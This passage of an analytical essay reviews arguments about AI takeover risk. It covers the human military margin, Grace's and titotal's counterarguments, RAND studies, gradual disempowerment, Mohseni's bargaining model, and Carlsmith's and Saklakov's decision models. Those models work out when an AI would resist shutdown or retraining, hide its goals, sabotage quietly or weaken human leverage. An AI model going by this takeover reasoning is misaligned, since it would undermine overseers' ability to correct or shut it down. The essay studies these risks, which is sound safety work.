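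Steckler draws a different lesson from the war, finding in his earlier study that although AI greatly increased the speed and scale of the airstrikes, it brought no strategic success and did not change how America fights. Arquilla (2026), in *The Latest Chapter In American Military Muddling*, also judges that air power failed strategically against Iran even with AI's help. If AI cannot yet win a war for the world's strongest military, it is harder to believe that it could soon defeat that military. This inference has limits because the aim in Iran was to defeat a state from the air, whereas an AI might work through its opponents' own systems.

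The war gives better support to a narrower version of Steckler's argument. Armies replace aircraft and tanks slowly, but they can connect a new language model to an existing platform quickly, and Steckler says that software is easier to build and spread than drones. Maven let AI influence what people aimed at but not control the weapons. A misaligned AI in that position couldn't seize a capital, but it could hide a threat, invent one, or direct fire at the wrong place. Scharre illustrates the value of a human check with Stanislav Petrov, the Soviet officer who saw a warning of five incoming American missiles in 1983 and correctly decided that the system was malfunctioning. Petrov doubted the warning partly because a real attack would have involved far more missiles. Someone who has to approve a target every minute or so has less opportunity to notice that kind of discrepancy.

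Governments say they want to keep such checks. After President Trump and President Xi met in Shenzhen in November 2026, China said in its account of the talks that the two countries should keep AI "always under human control". Voice of America reported that the US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, described an agreement that humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI. No written statement released after the talks included this agreement. Even a written promise to involve humans would not settle how much time and information they need. An officer who approves every recommendation without being able to check it is involved in the decision but adds very little to the safety margin.

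### What intelligence can buy

The number of tanks matters less if an AI can outthink everyone who controls them. In *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case*, Katja Grace (2022) questions the usual reason for expecting this, that humans dominate other animals because they are more intelligent. She points out that a Stone Age genius might struggle all day to get a pot of water, while an average American today can order drinks from across the ocean. Most of the difference comes from knowledge, tools and institutions that millions of people have built up.

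If human power comes from society rather than from individual minds, an AI somewhat cleverer than a person should not be able to match a whole society. The Manhattan Project took a hundred thousand people several years, even with the mathematician John von Neumann on the staff. Grace thinks that people who imagine a single AI quickly inventing superior weapons are confusing the achievements of one mind with those of a society.

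An AI would also need access to society's resources, and people decide how much to give it. A person's power depends on having a job, money, legal rights and others' trust, and an AI may have none of these. If it does valuable work, its owner collects the earnings. Employers who cannot verify an AI's motives have a reason to prefer people using simpler tools, at least where the AI is not much better at the job. Grace adds that greater intelligence often doesn't bring control, as with elephants, which are far more intelligent than gnats but do not rule them.

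Grace also objects to comparing advanced AI with unaided humans, because the humans it would face would have the best tools of their day. An AI that made pictures on its own initiative would have been much faster than an artist in 2015, but hardly faster than an artist with an image generator in late 2022. If people keep getting tools with the same abilities as AI agents, the gap may stay small for big, important tasks, where the time spent using a tool hardly matters. In some fields, AI may also have little room to improve on what people can already do. Even a superintelligence could not win more often at noughts and crosses than a careful child, and it probably could not forecast the weather much further ahead than people can.

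These points are stronger arguments against a sudden victory by one slightly superhuman AI than against a victory by many AIs together. Grace emphasises society's stored knowledge and coordination as sources of power, and guesses that AIs will be better than humans at using both. The hundreds of millions of AI copies that Karnofsky describes would themselves form a society. War is also competitive, and Grace expects competitive tasks to leave plenty of room for a better player to win, even against a very good opponent.

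The argument about tools has become harder to apply since 2022, because the most capable tools are now agents. People trying to keep up with a dangerous AI would probably rely on another AI from the same company or a rival company's model with similar training. That works if the second AI is trustworthy. Otherwise, people are back in the condition Carlsmith describes, where their safety depends on the motives of the systems they use for protection.

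### Brains against resources

Chess is one of the few settings where we can measure how much extra material makes up for a lack of skill. In *When do "brains beat brawn" in Chess?*, the blogger titotal played against Stockfish 14, a program far stronger than any human. Stockfish was rated 3549, while titotal was an amateur with an estimated rating of about 1100. In an even game, titotal's theoretical chance of winning was about 1 in 1.3 million. To make up for this, titotal removed some of Stockfish's pieces before the start.

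| Pieces removed from Stockfish's side | Amateur's advantage in material | Games the amateur won |
|---|---|---|
| One rook | 14% | about 2% |
| Two bishops | 18% | about 50% |
| The queen | 30% | about 90% |

With an extra queen, the amateur could avoid serious blunders and trade pieces at every opportunity, until Stockfish had too little left to set traps with. The extra rook was far less useful, although players normally count it as worth only slightly less than two bishops. A rook starts in the corner and usually matters late in the game, and by then Stockfish had won back most of the difference. An advantage therefore helps only if it can be used in time. An army might likewise be of little use if nobody mobilises it until an AI has done most of what it planned.

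titotal admits that the real world favours intelligence more than chess does, because it has secrets, betrayals and new technology. But humans could have a much larger advantage than one queen. A rogue AI that people discovered early might face all the world's militaries while it still depended on humans for electricity and servers. In titotal's words, it is "somewhat hard to outthink a missile".

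Readers of the post replied that a superintelligence would not let people discover it early. Others, commenting on the LessWrong version, *When do brains beat brawn in chess?*, objected to the choice of opponent and pointed to LeelaQueenOdds, a chess engine designed to play without its queen. It chooses moves on the assumption that its opponents are good but make mistakes, and it does extremely well against strong players. One commenter speculated that ordinary Stockfish does badly because it chooses moves on the assumption of perfect replies, against which a side without a queen has no hope anyway. A player rated around 2100 on Lichess had beaten a newer Stockfish at the first attempt when it started without a rook, but described being crushed by LeelaQueenOdds from a position that should have been an easy win.

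This reply greatly weakens the analogy. An AI trained on human writing and millions of conversations would have plenty of information about the mistakes people make, so it would resemble LeelaQueenOdds more than Stockfish. The experiment still shows that a large enough advantage in resources can overcome a given advantage in skill, but the advantage needed depends on how much information the more skilled player has about its opponent's weaknesses. Nobody has measured how large an advantage humans would need in a real conflict.

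titotal's broader case against imminent doom uses the image of two bullseyes. Writers on AI risk often say that safe values are a small target, which developers will probably miss. titotal answers that the ability to conquer the world is a small target too. An AI has to hit the second and miss the first before it can cause a catastrophe, which gives four possibilities:

| | Does not want to take over | Wants to take over |
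|---|---|---|
| **Cannot take over** | Flawed tool | Warning shot |
| **Can take over** | Friendly superhuman AI | Catastrophe |

titotal expects AIs to stay in the top row for a long time. Every complex program has bugs and every human has blind spots, so an AI will probably have flaws too, especially in tasks that developers never trained it for. Bobby Fischer was a world chess champion and also a believer in wild conspiracy theories. A plan for world conquest would involve steps that no computer can fully calculate in advance, so the AI would have to experiment, and experiments take time and can go wrong in public. In a short fight, titotal argues, the side with an overwhelming advantage in resources generally wins, much as a gorilla would beat Einstein in a cage. Intelligence wins in the long run, but only if the stronger side lets the contest last that long.

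An AI can have flaws and still win, though. *Stockfish is not a chess superintelligence (and it doesn’t need to be)* gives examples of positions that people understand better than Stockfish does, even though its rating is more than 800 points above the human record. Training also covers more of the relevant skills than the example of Fischer suggests. Companies want AIs that can plan, write software, manage organisations and negotiate, and these skills would all be useful in a takeover.

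### One attempt and many

A barrier that stops one AI may not stop the hundredth. If each attempt has an independent 1% chance of success, the chance that at least one succeeds is 10% after ten attempts and 63% after a hundred. Critics of titotal also argue that if today's AI cannot conquer the world, somebody will build a more capable one.

titotal's answer is that people learn from each failure, so the next AI would face a harder task. This makes a large difference to the numbers. If the first attempt has a 1% chance and each failure halves the chance of the next, the total risk never exceeds 2%, however many attempts follow. If AIs improve faster than defences do, so that the chance grows by half each time, ten attempts have a 73% chance of producing a success. A wide margin today is therefore good protection against a long series of attempts only if people keep widening it.

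Other AIs could help stop a rogue one. titotal imagines a thousand equally powerful safe AIs for each rogue one, in which case it would not matter how capable they all became. But as with Grace's tools, the thousand defenders might share the flaw that made the other one go rogue.

### RAND's studies

RAND, a research organisation known for its work on nuclear strategy, published three relevant pieces in 2025. One tested whether AI could cause human extinction. Michael Vermeer, who led the project, describes it in Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?*. He worked with an engineer and a mathematician. They started from the hypothesis that nobody could describe a scenario in which AI is conclusively an extinction threat, then looked for counterexamples involving nuclear war, disease and climate change. They considered only whether an AI could cause extinction, not whether it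 would try to.

They concluded that nuclear war would probably leave survivors, even if an AI launched every warhead in the world. They considered engineered pandemics a plausible threat, although an AI would still have to reach communities that had isolated themselves. Ordinary climate change would not be enough to cause extinction, but deliberately releasing much stronger greenhouse gases could be. In every case the AI would need to have extinction as its objective, control the physical systems involved, get people to help it and keep its secret, and continue operating after society had collapsed. The team judged this immensely difficult but not impossible, and recommended research on AI safety instead of a halt to development.

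The Existential Risk Observatory's main objection is that taking control requires far fewer deaths than extinction, as in the Dutch example. This is correct, so the study provides little evidence about the safety margin. RAND would not count a disaster as extinction if it left a few thousand survivors, because they could rebuild the species. But an AI could take over with almost everyone alive. It would still need physical control and human help, so the study's findings about those needs apply to takeover better than its conclusion about extinction does.

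RAND's other work makes the margin look narrower. Vermeer (2025), in *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI*, assumes that a catastrophic AI has already spread around the world and considers three emergency responses the United States might carry out alone. It could damage electronics with the electromagnetic pulse from nuclear explosions in space, try to shut down the internet, or release specialised AIs to compete with the rogue one or hunt it. The pulse might harm people more than it harms the AI, and other countries could mistake it for a nuclear attack. The internet has too many alternative connections for a complete shutdown. Hunter AIs might have whole data centres to use while the rogue AI relied on stolen computers, but they are speculative and could also escape control. Vermeer concludes that existing tools are unlikely to be reliable, that governments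 should plan together in advance, and that prevention matters most.

*Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes four two-hour exercises that examined how officials might respond. Current and former US officials, RAND analysts and outside experts played the president's senior security advisers. They first had to respond to a cyberattack that had turned vehicles, robots and infrastructure against people and killed 26 in Los Angeles. A week later in the scenario, they learned that uncontrolled AI agents were responsible and had begun to take over factories.

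Before they knew who was behind the attack, the participants thought that an attack by China would call for military preparations around Taiwan, that one by a rogue AI would call for rapid cooperation with China, and that it would be very hard to do both. Many said that current US capabilities were insufficient and that an effective response might be nearly impossible once the agents had spread so far. The exercise suggests that a government could waste its advantage in weapons by aiming them at the wrong enemy. It is not evidence that real AIs could spread so far, because the scenario assumed that they had.

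Steckler and the RAND researchers disagree less than their conclusions suggest. Steckler describes physical force, where humans have an enormous lead, while Vermeer and Smith's group describe computer networks, where an AI that had already spread would be hard to remove. The two margins depend on each other. Armies can destroy a data centre only if they know which one to target, and an AI that controls only networks could disrupt the communications people use to organise their defence, even if it could not hold territory. Vermeer's paper also leaves out local measures, such as cutting power to particular data centres, which are among the best options while an AI is still confined to a few places. Overall, the human margin appears wide early on but narrows quickly once an AI has spread.

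### What a wide margin does to an early attempt

If humans are this far ahead, a takeover attempt in the near future would very probably fail, so it would be a safer source of warning than the fast-takeover view implies. But the same lead also discourages AIs from trying, because it can make their chance of winning too low to justify an attempt. People would then have fewer failed takeovers to learn from, and more AIs would behave well because they had no better option.

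Some AIs might try anyway, either because a more powerful rival is about to replace them, as titotal expects, or because they misjudge their chances. An AI that knew military equipment mainly through documents might not realise how much of it is offline. Others may attempt something smaller, such as escaping from a test or stealing computing power. Steckler takes such incidents seriously but doesn't treat them as steps towards a military takeover. He also worries that dramatic takeover stories will lead policymakers and security officials to dismiss the whole subject, even though many measures against nearer dangers, particularly poorly controlled military AI, would also reduce the risk of takeover.

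A failed takeover attempt would be more useful as a warning if humans' margin over AI is going to shrink. Suppose someone expects the margin to last, and puts the later risk of takeover at only 2%, which a warning would cut to 1%. If people act on half of all failures, then under the two-stage model it is worth accepting at most about a 0.5% chance that the attempt succeeds. On Thornley's figures, an AI would need about twice that chance before trying. Someone who thinks the margin is wide now but will shrink as armies and companies hand more of their work to AI has a much stronger reason to want an early warning, because the later risk is high while the present one is still low.

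## The case that control could be lost without a fight

Armies protect people from an AI only if someone recognises it as an enemy and orders them to fight. People might instead give up control gradually, as they let AI do more of the work and make more of the decisions. No AI would have to attempt a takeover, so there would be no failed attempt for anyone to notice, and by the time people objected they might be unable to reverse the change. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) is the best-known account of how this could happen.

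### Why institutions serve people

Kulveit and colleagues argue that economies, states and cultures have reliably served human interests only because they needed human participation. In an interview about the paper, its coauthor David Duvenaud, a computer scientist, argues that competition favoured countries whose people had schooling and a say in government, because those countries fought better and produced more. "Life can only get so bad when you're needed," he says. AI that could produce and fight in people's place would remove that protection. Tom Davidson is sceptical of much of the argument, but in *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* he accepts that cultures have until now had to keep people economically productive, and therefore alive.

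The process can happen without anyone plotting it. A company that replaces its staff with cheaper AI grows at the expense of one that doesn't. It can spend its profits on lobbying and shaping public opinion, which makes further replacement easier. A state that taxes AI profits instead of wages has less reason to listen to its citizens, and AI gives it more influence over what they think. People might try to use the law to protect their economic position, but they would be relying on a state that was itself under pressure to use less human labour.

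Humans could lose influence this way while they still have jobs. *Who's in Charge?* (2026) suggests that people will compete against teams of humans and AI assistants before they compete against AIs working alone. If the people in those teams let the assistants' values shape the work, and the teams outperform everyone else, an increasing amount of important work will reflect values that no human chose.

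But people can depend on AIs without being disempowered. Christiano (2023), in *How Misalignment Could Lead to Takeover*, describes a future in which AIs run factories, do most trading and monitor one another before anything bad happens. He thinks AIs acting together could take over even in his optimistic futures, but in those futures people wait to put AIs in that position until they have good reason to believe the AIs would not try. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) counts disempowerment as permanent only if people lose meaningful influence and have no realistic way to get it back. They might keep their formal authority and prosperity throughout.

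Some people would accept this outcome or even choose it. Teslo (2026), in *Handing over humanity*, reports that many people in San Francisco's AI circles see ceding control to a benevolent AI as one of the better possible futures. An employee of a large AI company told her he would prefer a different outcome but could see no other option once superintelligence existed. A voluntary handover would not be a takeover, but if people had misjudged the AI, they would be as unable to correct the mistake as they would be after a takeover.

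### Whether people would let it happen

Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that gradual scenarios show society sliding towards catastrophe, with each change making the danger worse and none provoking a reaction that slows it down. Jedlička expects people to form their own views of what is happening and to organise, so the trend could branch, stall or reverse. The expectation of very powerful AI could cause major social conflict before such AI arrives, much as a rumour that a bank is failing can make it fail.

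Davidson objects that the convincing versions of the story depend on either misaligned AI or a few people gaining power over everyone else. If AIs do what their owners want, he argues, people can have them invest on their behalf and warn them when they are losing influence. Kulveit answers in *Also very rough response* that a government's AIs may serve the institution instead of the officials nominally in charge, who would end up approving whatever the AIs proposed. Davidson asks why those officials would not see this coming and adjust the AIs' goals. One of Kulveit's co-authors on the paper replies that leaders might see it coming and still accept a deal that keeps them rich and powerful for a century and leaves their AI in charge afterwards. Rivals might then have to take similar deals to keep up.

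Davidson is probably right that a population with trustworthy AI advisers would be hard to disempower by accident, and Jedlička is probably right that people would resist. But resistance works only if people can withhold something needed or do damage, so a strike achieves little if the employer no longer needs the strikers.

### How much leverage people need

Mohseni (2026) models this point in *Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable Under Capability Asymmetry*. Earlier bargaining models compare a peaceful deal with war, but Mohseni compares it with life before AI, because a deal can be better for people than war and still leave them worse off than before.

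Humans and the AI divide one unit of resources. If humans get a share x, their payoff is

1 − e^(−sx),

where s is how productive resources are in human hands. Before AI, humans had all the resources and s was 1, so their payoff was 1 − e^(−1), or about 0.63. AI makes human resources more productive, so people can be as well off as before with less. The share they need, written x_h, satisfies

1 − e^(−s·x_h) = 1 − e^(−1), so x_h = 1/s.

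If AI makes human resources ten times as productive, s = 10 and people need a tenth of everything.

Two more quantities describe their leverage. The AI's independence, θ, is the fraction of its full productivity that it would keep without human labour, institutions and infrastructure. It ranges from 0, for an AI that can produce nothing without people, to 1, for an AI that doesn't need them. The damage that humans can do, γ, is the output the AI would lose if bargaining failed, as a fraction of the most it could ever produce.

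Suppose the AI doesn't care about people. If it leaves them a share x, it produces 1 − x of its maximum output. If bargaining fails, it produces θ − γ. It therefore agrees only if 1 − x > θ − γ, which means that x must be less than 1 − θ + γ. Humans need more than x_h to be better off than before, so a deal that satisfies both sides requires

x_h < 1 − θ + γ.

People must also get a large enough share to keep working, but this share is smaller in Mohseni's examples. With s = 10, the condition becomes θ < 0.9 + γ. A fully independent AI meets it only if humans can destroy more than 10% of what the AI could produce. If they can destroy none of it, the AI must be less than 90% independent. The table gives these limits for other values of s.

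| Productivity of human resources (s) | Share people need (x_h) | Independence must be below, if γ = 0 | Independence must be below, if γ = 5% | Cost humans must exceed if the AI is fully independent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 33.3% | 66.7% | 71.7% | 33.3% |
| 10 | 10% | 90% | 95% | 10% |
| 100 | 1% | 99% | no limit | 1% |

The AI's capability doesn't appear in the condition because greater capability raises the AI's gains from cooperating and from acting alone in the same proportion. Capability matters indirectly, through γ. Suppose people could destroy 20 units of output. That is 20% of the maximum output of an AI that can produce 100 units, but only 2% for one that can produce 1,000. If the AI is fully independent and people need a tenth of all resources, 2% is too little. If s had also risen tenfold, to 100, people would need only 1% of resources, and the same threat would still be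 enough. The threat therefore becomes less effective when the AI's output grows faster than the productivity of human resources.

Even when the condition holds, people may not get a good deal. An AI that is faster, more patient or better at committing itself can leave them with only what keeps them working or what they would have if bargaining failed, whichever is higher. In one of Mohseni's examples, with s = 3, the AI gradually becomes more capable, more independent and a stronger bargainer. An acceptable deal exists until the AI is 67% independent, but once the AI is about 34% independent, the deal people actually get leaves them worse off than before AI.

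### Why good AIs might not last

An AI that cares about people would leave them a good share without needing anything in return. But developers copy, modify and retire AI systems all the time, and Mohseni's other main result is about which of them spread. Suppose each variant of an AI grows in proportion to the resources it keeps. An aligned variant leaves humans a share x_a, and a misaligned one leaves them nothing. Monitors catch a misaligned variant with probability q and take away a fraction σ of its resources. The misaligned variant spreads if

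σq < x_a.

If aligned variants give up 10% of their resources and a caught variant loses half, monitors must catch misaligned variants at least 20% of the time. Penalties for being caught include the developer retiring the model and customers abandoning it.

The situation is more fragile if AIs do the monitoring, because misaligned monitors report nothing. If monitors would catch a fraction q₀ of misaligned variants when every monitor is aligned, the misaligned variants die out only while their share of the population is below

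1 − x_a/(σq₀).

With the same numbers and q₀ = 80%, the limit is 75%. If misaligned AIs become better at hiding and q₀ falls to 25%, the limit falls to 20%. Above the limit, misaligned AIs take over the population without any variant having to attack anyone. Mohseni also simulated selection on the path described above. The average human payoff fell below its pre-AI level three-quarters of the way along the path when the mix of variants was fixed, and less than a third of the way along when selection was fast.

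The result assumes that the AIs that keep the most of their output grow fastest. At present, people decide which AIs to copy, and a company earns nothing from an AI that keeps its output for itself. This is closer to livestock breeding than to natural selection. The model accounts for this by counting the developer's choice as a penalty, but developers can select only against faults they detect. They may also favour whatever makes their company grow, which could differ from what benefits everyone else.

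### Whether people stay needed

Mohseni assumes, but does not derive, that AI becomes more independent of people as it becomes more capable. Independence would come from AI that can do all human work and robots that can run the whole supply chain for computing. An AI could be superhuman at software and still depend on people to build chip factories and power stations. New tasks for humans might also keep appearing, in which case the dependence might never end.

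*Plentiful, high-paying jobs in the age of AI*, by the economics writer Noah Smith (2024), uses comparative advantage to argue that people might keep well-paid jobs even if AI were better than them at every task. Suppose a given amount of computing power can produce $1,000 of value as a doctor or $2,000 as an engineer, while a human doctor produces $200 in the same time. The computing power is better used for engineering, so the human still works as a doctor. The argument works if something limits the supply of AI without limiting the supply of people, as a shortage of computing power would.

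Smith's example also shows what Mohseni thinks is missing. The human doctor and the AI engineer together produce $2,200, and the AI alone could produce $2,000. If the whole economy were like this, the AI would be about 91% independent and would give up at most 9% of resources for human help. If s = 10, people need 10% to be as well off as before AI, so they would have work but still be worse off.

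Mohseni reports Smith's main exception, which is that people could starve if AI's owners found it worthwhile to turn more and more energy into computing power. Horses suffered a similar fate when motor vehicles made other uses of land and human effort more profitable. Smith thinks governments would probably prevent this, and that the difficulty of making chips may prevent it anyway. He put more weight on the exception when he republished *Plentiful, high-paying jobs in the age of AI* in 2026. He wrote that the danger is AI taking too much land and energy, and called for some limit on data centres. He also assumes that humans own the AI, though he worries that AI could win ownership of its own means of production. His argument is therefore a good reason to expect jobs to last longer than many technologists think, but a much weaker reason to expect humans to keep control.

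### Whether an AI would want everything

Once an AI is fully independent and has nearly all the bargaining power, people's position depends on how much weight it gives to their interests compared with its own goal. Mohseni calls this weight α. With the payoff above, α has to exceed

κ/(κ + s/e),

where κ is how much the AI gets done per unit of resources. With s = 10, the required weight is 96.5% when κ is 100 and 99.6% when κ is 1,000. The exact figures depend on the units chosen for the two payoffs, but the trend towards perfect alignment does not.

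The trend depends on the AI's goals being insatiable, meaning that its gain from each extra unit of resources keeps growing relative to people's. If s and κ stay equal as they rise, the required weight stays at 73%. Mohseni also solved the model for 16,384 combinations of parameter values. About 42% of them required a weight of at least 90% when the AI's goals were insatiable, but none did when the value of the AI's goal did not grow with its capability. Trade alone kept people better off in 37% of cases either way, so the argument about leverage doesn't depend on insatiable goals.

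An AI as easily satisfied as the one Thornley and MacAskill describe would give up very little by leaving plenty for people. Barnett argues that an AI that no longer needs humans has less reason to harm them. Mohseni agrees that an AI with limited goals could easily satisfy people who care only about consumption. People who also want to be able to correct the AI are harder to satisfy, because every correction threatens its goal. The more likely they are to correct it, the more the AI has to care about them to accept their power to do so.

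Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, rejected the idea that a very capable AI would compete with people. He told TIME in January 2024 that AI systems will be "subservient to us" because "we set their goals", and that the desire to dominate has nothing to do with intelligence. He was closer to predicting that alignment will succeed, since he expected a long process of building guardrails into ever more powerful systems. Mohseni instead treats his view as a hope that AI will stay subordinate whatever it cares about. If developers can reliably set an AI's goals, people don't need leverage over it. But training can produce goals that nobody chose, as it did in the coin-collecting agent. LeCun said that smarter, good AIs would take down a badly behaved one, which also relies on most AIs being aligned.

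### Many AIs, many people and the law

Most of the model treats all AIs as one party. Real AIs may compete to work with people, which would raise what people get, but only up to the value of people's contribution, 1 − θ. That value falls to zero as the AIs become independent of people, however many AIs there are. One generous AI among many may not help for long either, because each AI that cares about people would prefer that another AI support them, and the AIs that give the most grow the slowest. Aligned AIs could still help by punishing misaligned ones, in which case the outcome would depend on how many AIs stay aligned.

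A bigger problem is that humans may not bargain as one party. If an AI can get what it needs from any of several identical groups, they undercut one another until each gets only what it would have had without a deal. A group has leverage only if it controls something the AI cannot get elsewhere. In one example, 5% of the population controls the computing supply chain. This group does not need the AI to give its interests any weight until the AI is 92% independent. Everyone else, who is also assumed to have less bargaining power and more to lose from conflict, needs the AI to give their interests a weight of 81% when it is only half independent. Controlling chips can therefore preserve leverage for a small group while most people have none.

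According to Mohseni, the economist Robin Hanson argued in 2009 that a law all parties accept matters most, and that under it people could live on retirement income from what they own. This hope is strongest if AIs use the same law to settle disputes among themselves, because taking human property might then make their own less secure. But people who live on investments need the law more than people with jobs do. A reply to Davidson's post points out that a worker who loses their savings can still earn a living, while a pensioner who loses a pension may starve. If humans no longer have any leverage, they need something else to enforce the law for them, either another AI, which might or might not care about people, or a restraint built into the AI itself, which is a form of alignment.

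### Leverage from the ability to fight

Mohseni's γ measures people's ability to fight, whether or not they use it. With s = 10 and a fully independent AI, people could keep the tenth of resources they need if they were able to destroy 15% of the AI's potential output, but not if they could destroy only 5%, even if they lived equally peacefully in both cases.

British history offers an example of this kind of leverage. Kulveit uses the monarchy to show how a ruler can lose power while its forms survive, since officials still collect taxes in the king's name but the king has little say in them. A commenter under *Also very rough response* objects that kings did not lose power quietly. Charles I was beheaded, Parliament's supporters overthrew James II, and the American colonies won their independence in a war. Later monarchs gave way peacefully, having seen what happened to those who refused.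 The commenter infers that AIs might seize some countries by force before others surrendered to them. The same history suggests that a believable threat can win concessions for generations after the fighting ends.

People could lose this kind of leverage even without disarming. An AI that shares resources only because people threaten it has a reason to weaken the threat. It could offer to take over security work, or spread out its operations until no single shutdown would do it much harm. The threat also becomes less believable as people come to depend on AI. A government might order a shutdown over a minor dispute if only a few office tools would stop working, but it might never order one that would stop hospitals, food deliveries and the power grid, and the AI would know this. Mohseni's γ doesn't capture that reluctance, because the model assumes that the AI suffers the threatened harm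 whenever bargaining fails.

This complicates the case for welcoming an early failed takeover attempt. Such a failure could help people keep their leverage if it persuaded them to maintain off-switches, train staff who can work without AI and use monitors unrelated to the systems they watch. But an AI that expects people to hand over more power every year has good reason to cooperate. Gradual handover could therefore make people less safe and a visible attempt less likely.

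People would then have to look for warning signs in how much they depend on AI. Mohseni recommends tracking how much of the labour, chips and electricity that AI systems use still requires humans, and preserving the ability to damage AI's interests. Any agreement meant to bind future AIs faces the commitment problem that Fearon described, so Mohseni advises making it while people can still halt development. An agreement made later would reflect the AI's greater bargaining power.

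## Would an AI try on a slim chance or wait?

An AI that expects people to give it more power every year gains by waiting. But if an AI expects its developer to replace it next month, a poor chance of taking over now may be the best it will ever get. How often AIs attempt early takeovers will depend on how they weigh a small chance today against what they expect from the future.

### What an attempt requires

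In *A framework for thinking about AI power-seeking*, Carlsmith lists the conditions under which a rational AI would attempt a takeover. Some require the AI to be able to make plans, act on them in the case at hand, and stick to them long enough to carry them out. It must also think of takeover as an option. Someone fetching coffee for a friend doesn't normally consider conquering the world to make sure the coffee arrives.

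The AI must also care about causing some outcome in the world, and care far enough into the future for a takeover to succeed and be useful. If it only wants to deliver coffee within five minutes, a takeover that takes a month doesn't help. Carlsmith considers this a weak point in the classic arguments for AI risk, which often assume that an AI will care about the entire future, although the tasks developers train it for might last only a year.

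An AI that meets these conditions compares its favourite takeover plan with its "best benign alternative", which is the best thing it could do without taking over. Carlsmith describes five factors in the comparison:

- how much the AI values the best benign alternative (B)
- its ambition, or how much it values the situation it would be in after a successful takeover (A)
- its inhibition, or how much it dislikes what it would have to do to get there, such as lying or killing (I)
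- its estimate of its chance of success (p)
- how it values a failed attempt (F)

It attempts a takeover when

p × (A − I) + (1 − p) × F > B.

This is the inequality from the first section with inhibition added. In that section's example, an AI valued success at 100, failure at 0 and cooperation at 2, so it needed a 2% chance of winning to try. If its dislike of lying and violence took 60 off the value of success, it would need a 5% chance. If it took off more than 98, the AI would cooperate even if it were certain to win.

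How much an AI would want to take over depends on what kind of takeover it could achieve. Carlsmith points out that a person might like to be handed a flourishing kingdom but not want to rule one they first had to destroy with nuclear weapons. An AI that needed allies with different goals would also have to share what it gained.

Carlsmith argues that the classic arguments avoid most of these complications by assuming that an AI could take over easily and in many different ways. If such an AI dislikes lying, it can look for a route that involves nothing it counts as a lie. An AI with a slim chance and only one or two possible routes can't be so selective, so even an imperfect dislike of deception learned in training could stop it.

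### How the threat of shutdown changes the odds an AI needs

Saklakov (2026), in *Formal Analysis of AGI Decision-Theoretic Models and the Confrontation Question*, puts numbers on the alternative to fighting. An AI receives a reward of 1 for each time step that it keeps running. It multiplies the value of future rewards by a discount factor γ for every step it has to wait. As long as humans are in control, there is a probability s at each step that they shut it down for good. If the AI complies, its expected total reward is

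1 / [1 − γ(1 − s)].

If it seizes control, it gives up the current step's reward and pays a one-off cost C, but then runs for ever. That is worth

γ / (1 − γ) − C.

With a discount factor of 0.99 and a 1% chance of shutdown per step, compliance is worth about 50 and permanent control is worth 99 − C, where C is the value the AI loses by fighting. Saklakov concludes that the AI should fight unless C is above 48.75.

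However, Saklakov assumes that a takeover always succeeds, which rules out slim chances altogether. Suppose instead that it succeeds with probability p and that the AI gets nothing if it fails. The AI then fights only if

p × γ / (1 − γ) − C > 1 / [1 − γ(1 − s)].

If fighting carries no penalty, the AI should fight only if p, its chance of winning, is above 50.25/99, or about 51%. Otherwise it should comply. If the chance of shutdown is 50% per step, compliance is worth about 2, so a chance of winning of about 2% is enough to justify fighting. The table shows how the required odds change, again with a discount factor of 0.99.

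| Chance of shutdown per step | Value of compliance | Odds needed if fighting costs nothing | Odds needed if fighting costs 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 91.0 | 92% | never worth it |
| 1% | 50.3 | 51% | 61% |
| 10% | 9.2 | 9% | 19% |
| 50% | 2.0 | 2% | 12% |

If each step is a month, an AI with a 1% chance of shutdown per step can expect to run for about eight years, and one with a 50% chance for about two months. Only the second would gamble on a slim chance of success, and only if the attempt itself carried a very small penalty. A penalty of 10, applied whether it wins or loses, makes the chance of success it needs six times as high.

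Impatience also discourages fighting. With a discount factor of 0.9 and a 1% chance of shutdown, compliance is worth 9.2 and permanent control only 9, so the AI complies even if it is sure to win. This illustrates Carlsmith's condition that the AI must care about what happens far enough into the future.

Saklakov also considers how people would respond. If the AI would gain by fighting, each side has a reason to strike first, much as in Goldstein's argument, so peace can last only if fighting would leave the AI worse off. When the AI might fail, people can ensure this by keeping its chance of winning low enough, without changing its goals. But the more readily they shut AIs down, the lower that chance has to be. A developer that raised the chance of shutdown from 1% to 50% per step would get rid of misaligned AIs sooner, but its security would have to keep their chance of winning below 2%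 instead of 51%.

### Waiting for better odds

In Saklakov's model, an AI should attack immediately or never, because its chance of winning and the cost of fighting stay the same over time. Saklakov acknowledges that the analysis would be more complex if the AI could improve its chances by waiting. It might well be able to do so, given how fast AI abilities are growing.

Suppose an AI has a 2% chance of taking over now and would have a 40% chance later, if its developer had not replaced it by then. Let r be the chance that the developer replaces it first. If the AI cares only about taking over, it acts now when

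2% > (1 − r) × 40%,

r > 95%.

So the AI should act now only if it is more than 95% likely to lose its later opportunity. This threshold depends on the ratio between its chances of winning now and later. If waiting would only double its chance, from 2% to 4% or from 20% to 40%, it should act now once it is more than 50% likely to be replaced first.

If the better opportunity were a year away, a 95% chance of being replaced before then would correspond to about a 22% chance each month. Developers release new models every few months, but they don't necessarily delete the old ones. *AI models will secretly scheme to protect other AI models* (Kahn, 2026) reports that Anthropic tells its Claude models, in the constitution it trains them to follow, that it will try to preserve the weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) of models it no longer offers. An AI that believed this might hope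 to be run again one day.

The calculation also leaves out anything the AI gains by cooperating in the meantime. If cooperating until its replacement is worth 2% as much to the AI as a successful takeover, a 2% chance of winning gives it no reason to attempt one, even if replacement is certain. Paying AIs for good behaviour would further reduce their incentive to try, and so would training them to be risk-averse, as Forethought proposes in *Risk-Averse AIs*.

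Retraining can end an AI's opportunity to seize power as effectively as replacement can. *Can the AI afford to wait*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, describes a hypothetical AI in training that has a goal meaningless to humans and has learned to hide it. Waiting is risky for this AI, so it may try to seize power while still fairly weak. *Wouldn't weak AI agents provide warning* adds that people may discard a model after testing it, and that the more capable AIs in development probably won't share its goal.

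But a weak AI may settle for quiet sabotage, as the misaligned model does in the March 2028 scenario from Redwood Research. It finds several security flaws in its data centre but doesn't use them, because no plan that uses them is promising enough to justify the risk of getting caught. It never attempts a takeover, but its successor, deployed that December, eventually takes over. If early schemers behave like this one, people will get little warning from them.

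### Leaving it to a successor

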